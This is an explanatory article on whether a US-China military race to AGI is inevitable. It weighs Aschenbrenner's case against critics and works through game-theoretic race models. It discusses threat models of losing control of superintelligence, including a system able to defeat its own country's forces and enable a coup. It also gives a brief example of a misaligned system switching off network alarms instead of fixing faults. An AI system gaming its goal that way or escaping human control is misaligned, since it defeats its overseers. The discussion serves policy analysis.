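# Is a military race to artificial general intelligence inevitable? The arguments, the dangers and the question of control

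## What is meant by a military race to AGI?

A military race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contest in which rival states each try to be the first to build AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, because they expect it to give them military power. Discussion of such a race mostly concerns the United States and China. Observers disagree about whether it has begun and how near AGI is. Many politicians, military officers and company leaders nonetheless predict that states will develop AGI for military power regardless of what any one state decides. Supporters of this prediction, the inevitability claim, usually add that their own side should build AGI first because someone will build it, but that advice could be bad even if the prediction is right.

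### The basic terms

An AI system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it can do many different kinds of work, such as that of an accountant, a programmer and a staff officer, each about as well as a competent person in the job. A chess program that can beat every grandmaster does not count, because it is useless for anything else. Writers differ on how capable the system must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans, while other writers require only ordinary human ability.

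Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An example would be a single system that outdid the best chemists at chemistry, the best generals at planning and the best diplomats at negotiation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between ASI and people might be as wide as the gap between people and frogs. They also explain why some researchers expect ASI to follow AGI quickly. AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which then help more with the next generation, and the loop may extend to the design and manufacture of chips. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents inside AI companies is arguably an early stage of it, though they also cite the philosopher David Thorstad for one of the strongest cases against the idea.

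Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Training one model can occupy tens of thousands of processors in a data centre for months. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. If an operator asks a system to reduce the number of alarms on a computer network, an aligned system repairs the faults, whereas a misaligned one might switch off the alarms.

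In international relations, an arms race occurs when rival states build up military power in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. The standard example is the nuclear race of the Cold War. At its peak, the United States and Russia held over 70,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. Both the rivalry and the faster buildup are necessary for an arms race. An army that buys better software because its payroll is slow, for example, is not in one, because it is not responding to a rival.

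A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. This can happen even if no government wants a war. For example, a state may build a missile shield only to protect its cities. But the shield could stop the missiles its neighbour relies on to deter an attack, so the neighbour builds more of them.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949 did not provide one, since the United States still could not dictate to the Soviet Union. A state would come closer if it could find and destroy every rival submarine and mobile launcher before a war began. Some analysts fear that ASI would make this possible, while the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures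 to prevent it. Even if Fearon is right, governments that believe the first state to reach ASI could dominate the rest have reason to treat a rival's research as a threat, including research the rival regards as civilian.

### Four things people call a race

People use the phrase "military AI race" for at least four different activities, and they often offer evidence of one as evidence of another.

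The plainest sense of a military race is the adoption of AI that already exists. The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, is doing this on a large scale. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence and supports command and control. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes surging use of the system and investment in it across the services. GenAI.mil, a portal that the department opened in December 2025, has had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov. The department's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included its first dedicated line for autonomy and AI, worth $13.4 billion, MeriTalk reported.

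States also compete in AI generally, for the leading companies, data centres, the best researchers and export markets, much as they have competed over cars or telephone networks. Military strength is one of several reasons. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan belongs mainly to this general competition. On its website, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) listed the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security.

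A race to AGI in the narrower sense requires states to aim at AGI itself, want to reach it before their rivals, and speed up because of what those rivals do. Evidence for such a race must concern states' intentions and programmes. The $13.4 billion request is poor evidence, because a military can spend that sum on drones and software without any plan for AGI.

Lastly, states might race to AGI while cutting back on safety. For example, a government might need three months to test whether a new model reliably follows instructions, but believe its rival is two months behind. If it skips the test, it has entered what Rendall and colleagues call a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. People could then lose control of AI altogether, which they regard as the only danger in an AI race without precedent in earlier arms races. Racing and cutting back on safety are still separate decisions,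 because a state could use part of a long lead for testing, or be careless even without a rival.

An argument that a race is inevitable can therefore be strong for one activity and weak for another. Armies are already adopting AI, so the claim that they will use it hardly needs defending. The claim that governments will sprint towards AGI and drop their precautions is much bolder and needs separate evidence.

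### How a civilian product would reach a military

Governments built the first atomic bombs in secret, for war. Most of the work towards AGI, by contrast, has so far come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They sell the results mainly to businesses and private customers. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Their models are general, so an army can use them without much redesign. A model that summarises contracts for a law firm can summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence officer. An AGI could enter the Pentagon by the same route as today's models, which does not require anyone to design a weapon. A company first trains a model for the open market. The department then gives its staff access through its own portal, GenAI.mil, which offers service members commercial models, according to UA.News' *Pentagon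 renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. Contractors connect military data and tools. In July 2026, for example, the department awarded Accenture Federal Services an $821 million task order for work on the War Data Platform, its central data hub, according to ExecutiveGov. Finally, officers and officials give the systems work to do.

A government could also start its own AGI project or take over a company's. Unless one does, foreign observers will find it hard to tell commercial work from military work. A new data centre may serve advertisers, the armed forces or both, and a nervous rival may assume that its purpose is military.

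### How the idea spread

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Rendall and colleagues count him among the writers who argued that the first state or private group to reach superintelligence might be able to take over the world. That power would be the prize in a race, although no government was visibly competing for it in 2014.

Public debate over the next few years concerned a more modest technology, lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In 2015 the computer scientist Toby Walsh led an open letter calling for a ban on them, and Conn reports that more than 20,000 people had signed it by March 2017. She also reports that the Pentagon requested $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry at the end of 2015, and that Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, wanted competitors to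 wonder "what's behind the black curtain". Walsh, whose worry was almost the reverse of Bostrom's, expected armies to field "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians.

The 2017 Asilomar principles are 23 short statements on the development of AI. One reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not cover AGI, and a separate principle deals with companies that race each other. Some of the researchers Conn interviewed doubted that the arms race principle would achieve much. Bart Selman of Cornell said that whether a race can be avoided is a different and possibly much harder question than whether it should be. Dan Weld of the University of Washington objected that the principle had no practical form. He said that it takes two to race, and that each side would blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate.

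The two strands joined in 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the free world must get to superintelligence first. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The AI Action Plan followed in 2025, along with orders to the armed forces. On 14 August 2025, the Deputy Secretary of Defense moved the Pentagon's AI office under the department's research chief to carry out the plan's instruction to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

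Over this decade, both the technology at issue and the people who spoke of a race changed. In 2017, researchers warned of an arms race in crude autonomous weapons because they wanted to prevent it. By 2024, the Commission was using the word "racing" for the pursuit of AGI that it recommended to the government. Facts about weapons do not explain this change by themselves, because the two races were for different technologies.

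### How near is AGI?

Experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, partly because they answer different questions. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey predates the present generation of systems, and Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade, while a few think it has already arrived. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, says in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* that even superintelligence is only 12 to 18 months away, though he adds that AI's abilities are "spiky", with great strength in mathematics, for example, and weakness in parts of common sense. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on 19 November that some experts think superintelligence may come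 as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* relates that the research group AI Futures published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI automated coding in 2027, then at the end of 2025 moved its date for superintelligence to 2034. The group has since moved its dates earlier again. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the original scenario as science fiction. Other sceptics accept that AI may improve quickly but expect procurement, production and the habits of large organisations to slow its effects. Experts also have no agreed threshold for AGI and can disagree about whether a given system qualifies, so a government planning for a race cannot treat any single year as settled.

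### Why "super intelligence" does not mean superintelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. Laws, earlier regulations and existing contracts keep the old term. A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Public opinion was another motive. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* mentions a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

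The order defines "Super Intelligence" as exactly the technologies that US law already defined as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. Spam filters and route planners both fit this description. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress, so the legal meaning may change.

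The Pentagon followed on 13 November 2026 by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that it had moved beyond experimental prototypes and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". Existing programmes, tenders and partnerships would continue without interruption, according to the same announcement. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Marine Corps had already told its personnel in October that the new term covers the same technologies and leaves the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use unchanged.

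The office therefore had the same software on 14 November as on 12 November. Its name changed because of an instruction to the whole executive branch, including agencies that process passports. Evidence of superintelligence would be a system that far outperformed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in tests that outsiders could repeat. Vincent writes that the change of term represents no new technological milestone, and some experts cited in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) call the term more aspirational than accurate.

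The confusion could still do harm abroad. UA.News, a Ukrainian outlet, called the new body the "Superintelligence Office", in one word, though the same article explained that superintelligence does not yet exist. An official in Beijing who read only the headline and Stanley's promise of decisive superiority might conclude that the United States had built ASI or was close to it, and advise a response. The ambiguity may also spread into company documents. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make "super intelligence" a mandatory term. However, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) found no details of the plan and noted that a binding rule could be challenged on free-speech grounds.

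## What are the arguments that the race cannot be avoided?

The best-known case for the inevitability claim is still Aschenbrenner's essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He says he is describing what will happen, whether or not it is a good thing. The project need not mean nationalisation, and he imagines AI companies working for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. This financial interest is a reason to check his premises carefully, though it does not make them false.

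Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Five arguments recur, and they are easier to test when written out as premises.

### Decisive advantage

1. The first state to build superintelligence will be able to dominate all the others.
2. No great power can accept domination by a rival.
3. A great power can prevent this only by building superintelligence first.

Therefore every great power must race.

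Aschenbrenner defends premise 1 in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers that could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition, with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. In his account, better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

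He also argues that the United States should win the race. A dictator with superintelligence could command robot police and soldiers who never disobey, so neither a coup nor a revolt could end the regime. Because he does not claim to know which values are right, he bases his case on the ability of democracies to correct their mistakes.

Offensive realism, the political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of international relations, supports premise 2. Offensive realists argue that because no authority stands above states to protect them, and no state can be sure what the others intend, the safest position is to be stronger than everyone else. Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applies the theory to AI and thinks AI will very likely be used in war. Offensive realists see a rival's restraint as an opportunity to get ahead. Defensive realists,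 however, think states mainly want security, so they would expect a state to race only if it felt threatened.

The argument depends most on premise 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a finishing line. Countries do not race for GDP, for example, because there is no point at which one of them has won. If superintelligence does not bring dominance, a state that comes second can catch up. Premise 3 is doubtful for a different reason. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose theory Delaney describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also think states will fear a rival's superintelligence. But they expect frightened states to attack the rival's data centres, which is a way to prevent domination without winning a race.

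### Dual use

1. Businesses and consumers will keep paying for more capable AI, because it saves labour, writes software and helps to cure diseases.
2. AI that is capable enough for this work can also do military work.
3. No government will give up the civilian benefits.

Therefore the military technology will arrive even if no government orders it.

Much of the argument that the race cannot be avoided is plausible. Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics* quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026) also treats AI as a general-purpose technology, and describes the rivalry as one over chips, data centres and the ability of institutions to adopt AI.

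The difficulty is in premise 1, which must cover AGI as well as better products. A hospital that buys software to read scans has not asked for a system that can replace its whole staff. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military from civilian uses. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, and no economy depends on superintelligence before it exists. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to identify. Hendrycks also rejects the all-or-nothing view, and told The Washington Times (2025) that governments can be "surgical" about preventing instability while consumers still benefit.

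The dual-use argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from decisive advantage. If AI spreads through economies as electricity did, rivals will have it too, and the first developer will gain no lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by comparing AGI to nuclear technology, which also had civilian uses but was developed by governments first for war. He must then give up most of the reassurance that the electricity comparison offers, including the idea that private demand alone will produce AGI.

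### Distrust

1. A state that secretly broke an agreement to stop would gain a decisive lead.
2. The other parties could not detect the breach in time to respond.
3. No state will keep an agreement on those terms.

Therefore no agreement to stop can hold.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" and contrasts it with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more. An agreement to keep no warheads would have been much more fragile, because a country that secretly built even a small arsenal would have faced opponents with none. He thinks a halt to superintelligence would be fragile for the same reason.

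The most important phrase here is "in time" in premise 2. If a secret project could succeed in three months, inspectors who needed six would be too late. If it took three years and a huge new data centre, slow and imperfect inspection might be enough. Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to notice the construction. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner is too pessimistic about international collaboration and does not properly consider a pause.

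### Technological momentum

1. If people can build a powerful technology, somebody will.
2. People can build AGI.

Therefore somebody will build AGI.

This is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and societies adapt to it. Telos' *The geopolitical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) says the march towards superintelligence follows "the relentless logic of technological power". *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers some historical support, arguing that there are few world-ending technologies because scientists have discovered so few, rather than because people chose not to build them. Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for Marine Corps University Press, says that humanity is "unavoidably" about to inflict the shock of AGI on itself.

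The argument depends almost entirely on premise 1, which is very hard to test. If nobody has built a technology, a determinist can always say that its time has not come. In Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb, officials play a larger role than determinism allows. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility early, but Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. In 1941 the US committee in charge ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the full-scale American effort began only that December. Even if premise 1 is true, it sets no date, so a slow international project that finished in 2050 would satisfy it as well as a race that finished in 2028.

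### The rival has already started

1. China is racing to AGI, or soon will be.
2. If the United States does not race, China will get there first.
3. The United States cannot accept that outcome.

Therefore the United States must race.

Zweibelson writes that Western democracies are already in a "frantic security race" with authoritarian competitors. Aschenbrenner was more careful in 2024, writing about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI and recommending that Americans plan for a full Chinese effort. Planning for one may be prudent, but it is not evidence that the effort exists. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not believe that a race to AGI was under way. The argument depends on premise 1, which is a factual claim about what Beijing is doing. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a race has begun, and states could still agree to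 end it.

### From faster armies to AGI

Zweibelson's article shows how evidence about ordinary military AI can end up in an argument about AGI. While discussing the fear that China might win the AGI race, he cites Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill's remark that once one side uses AI to make decisions faster, the other comes under pressure to do the same. The remark is about armies adopting decision software, and it is quite convincing on that subject, since a headquarters that needs a day to plan a strike has good reason to worry about an enemy that needs an hour.

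But the slower army can solve its problem by buying better planning software. It does not have to be first, and its government does not have to build AGI. The remark supports the case for an AGI race only if AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, which is the point in dispute. *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry*, published by TRENDS Research & Advisory, quotes Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Citing that claim as evidence of an AGI race leaves the same gap, because Putin was speaking of AI in general. It shows that a powerful leader attached great importance to AI, but not that Russia had a programme to build AGI.

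### If the premises are only probable

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and somebody else is racing or likely to race. If each assumption is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true is 41%. If each is 90% likely, it is 66%. Both figures are far too low to call a race inevitable, though the true figure could be higher because the assumptions are connected. For instance, a rapid intelligence explosion would make both early AGI and a decisive advantage more likely.

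Supporters also cannot simply add together the five arguments, which lead to different conclusions. Dual use and technological momentum are reasons to expect AGI to arrive, while decisive advantage and distrust are reasons to expect governments to rush to build it.

A government may sensibly prepare for something that is 41% likely, but it should then also prepare for the dangers of racing, including a 10% chance of losing control. It should also be modest about political forecasts, and the claim that a race is inevitable is mostly a political forecast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. For example, commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

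### How a prediction can start a race

A race to AGI could begin because one country expects it, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. For example, American officials might predict that China will race and so fund a secret crash programme. Chinese officials, who had been thinking mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals, might learn of the programme and start their own. The Americans would then point to the Chinese programme as proof that they were right.

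Aschenbrenner expects leaps in AI capability, soaring company valuations and trillion-dollar data centres to alert the Chinese leadership to what it would lose by falling behind. So on his account, China's effort would be partly a response to progress led by the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a state can influence whether its opponent races, and so should not treat the opponent's choice as fixed.

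The objection that predicting a race can cause one applies only if the rival has not yet decided whether to race. If Beijing would race in any case, the prediction is correct, and American silence would not prevent the race.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the assumptions used to justify it. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care most about survival. They add that such an advantage would require a very fast leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and that the new system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. If all this is true, they argue, a state that races faces three dangers, any one of which could destroy what it was trying to protect.

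War could break out before the system was finished. If American superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have good reason to stop the project while it still could. It might try a limited attack on data centres and chip plants, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of this. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its project, but the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a superintelligence project would leave traces in energy use, supply chains and the activity of researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for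 safety. Tighter security would not remove the danger, because China could keep pace by stealing the research and would have more reason to attack if its spies were shut out.

If the project survives, its builders have to control the system it produces. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' assumptions make failure to control it both worse and more probable, though they take no position on how likely it is. A system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat its own country's. And if capabilities leap fast enough to leave all rivals behind, engineers will have very little time to check whether control methods that worked on the last version still work on the new one.

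Even if the United States beat China to a system it could control, that system would endanger American democracy. A company, project leader or part of the security establishment that controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries. A coup would become far easier, and liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. Racing adds to the danger because it requires speed and secrecy, which make public oversight difficult.

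Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other won't. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The wider this gap, the less certain a state needs to be that its rival will hold back before restraint makes sense, so inspections need not be perfect.

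This is a strong argument that racing is unwise, but a weaker one that states will avoid it. Two frightened governments in a trust dilemma can both race and then have no reason to stop. An offensive realist would also object that some governments want dominance as well as safety, and might race even if they were sure the other side would not.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples supports the case for racing. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy, which would make building less attractive. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, but without one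 a rational government might well go ahead.

### The racers' best answer

Aschenbrenner replies that the United States should get ahead so that it can slow down later. With a two-month lead, it would have to rush. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months at a critical moment or use much more of its compute for alignment. Once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted safety rules and limits on its own superintelligence work. Aschenbrenner also thinks that leaving superintelligence to private companies would be worse for democracy than a government project. A chief executive might be able to overthrow the government, whereas a government project would be subject to checks from courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders.

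The reply is persuasive about loss of control, as long as the leader spends its extra time on safety. It is only half convincing about democracy. Generals can refuse illegal orders, but Aschenbrenner himself warns that a dictator's robot army would never refuse, and an American robot army might not either.

Aschenbrenner's plan does not adequately address the risk of war. The two-year lead that reassures Washington would terrify Beijing, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes in the early period. The United States would also be offering China his deal just when China could see that it was about to lose and still had a chance to attack. To accept, Chinese leaders would have to trust a country on the verge of overwhelming power not to use it against them, with no way to check that promise or enforce it later. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because the parties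 could not trust each other, but his own deal has the same problem.

His answer does work as a fallback. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, and a government that had tried and failed to reach an agreement would rather be ahead than behind. But a government can keep a lead as insurance without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman note that the dominant view in US politics in 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require such a race.

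## What do mathematical models of a race show?

The claim that states cannot avoid a race is largely a claim about incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is therefore a natural way to test it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sums up the usual argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". On this view the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to stop but nobody can risk it. Whether states face this dilemma depends heavily on how dangerous they think racing is.

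### Two games that look alike

Suppose two states each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both race, each scores 2, because they have spent heavily and neither has gained a lead. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, in which case both score 0. These scores are invented to show how the reasoning works.

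Let the risk of catastrophe be 10% if one state races and 20% if both do. A state that races alone then has a 90% chance of scoring 4, which is worth 3.6 on average. One state's average scores are:

| | It holds back | It races |
|---|---|---|
| The other holds back | 3 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 |
| The other races | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

Racing is better in both rows, so each state races and each ends up with 1.6, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help, because each state would gain by breaking it even if it fully trusted the other to keep its word.

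Now raise the risks to 40% and 50% and leave everything else alone:

| | It holds back | It races |
|---|---|---|
| The other holds back | 3 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 |
| The other races | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

Racing is now the better choice for a state only if the other state races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices where neither state would do better by changing only its own. Both states can hold back, or both can race. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to do the same.

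A race between rational states is therefore inevitable in the first game, but in the second it depends on what each state expects the other to do. This difference comes entirely from the estimate of danger. With these scores, if one state holds back, the other does better to hold back too once the risk from racing alone passes 25%. If the risk were 40% with one state racing and more than 70% with both, a state would do best to hold back even if the other raced.

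Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with similar scores, and warn readers to give little weight to anything but the order of the scores. That advice is sound when the table includes no risk, but once a catastrophe is possible, the size of the scores also matters, because a government must decide how much danger an extra point is worth.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

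States can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

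A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its average score. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower scores s(1 − e) on average. Overtaking is worthwhile if

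s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. If it were any more careful, the follower would overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

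In this model, the same lead is four times as dangerous between bitter enemies as between mild rivals. This qualifies Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives the United States time to be careful. A lead does reduce the danger, but hostility offsets that benefit, and a government that describes the race as a fight for survival may be increasing that hostility.

The most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams at maximum enmity whose capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing, 33% if they know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. A team that knows it is just behind can tell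 how small a cut in safety would let it win, and the leader has to guard against that cut. Ignorance of all capabilities is always safest in the model, but when enmity is low and teams differ little in capability, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

More teams usually make matters worse. With five teams instead of two, the three figures rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. The exception is when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

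The finding about information concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, so it does not necessarily count against inspections. In a stag hunt, a state needs to know whether its rival is holding back. Inspectors might be able to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden system without revealing who would be ahead if everyone trained one.

The model is of little use for judging whether states can avoid a race, because every team in it is already trying to build the AI and none can stop. It also excludes enmity above 1, so it does not cover a team that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

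### The RAND model

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of developing AGI. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added danger of misuse, war and loss of control.

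The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating alone, multiplied by the difference in value between coming first and coming second. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 76 minus the cost, so it gains if the cost is 10 and loses if the cost is 20. When the cost is 20, the countries are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

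In this model, a country does better to accelerate if its rival has accelerated, however great the danger. This is because the model assumes that both countries face the full danger as soon as one of them accelerates, so a second racer adds none. That assumption favours racing. If two careless projects are more likely to end in disaster than one, the case for joining a race is weaker and can disappear. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their results. Others include an advantage for the country that comes second, which might copy the leader cheaply, and small accidents that turn the public against a country that races.

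They conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and have a way to coordinate. The algebra gives only the condition for a prisoner's dilemma. They do not estimate A, B, x or c, so the claim that the condition holds today is a judgement.

### If the game is repeated

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, and this repetition can make cooperation easier because a state that cheats now may face retaliation later. Repetition does not help in a prisoner's dilemma if both sides know which round is the last. Each will cheat in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If neither side knows when the game will end and both care enough about the future, the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement.

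AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round and let the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. They then test an agreement under which both countries keep to the baseline, but if one accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

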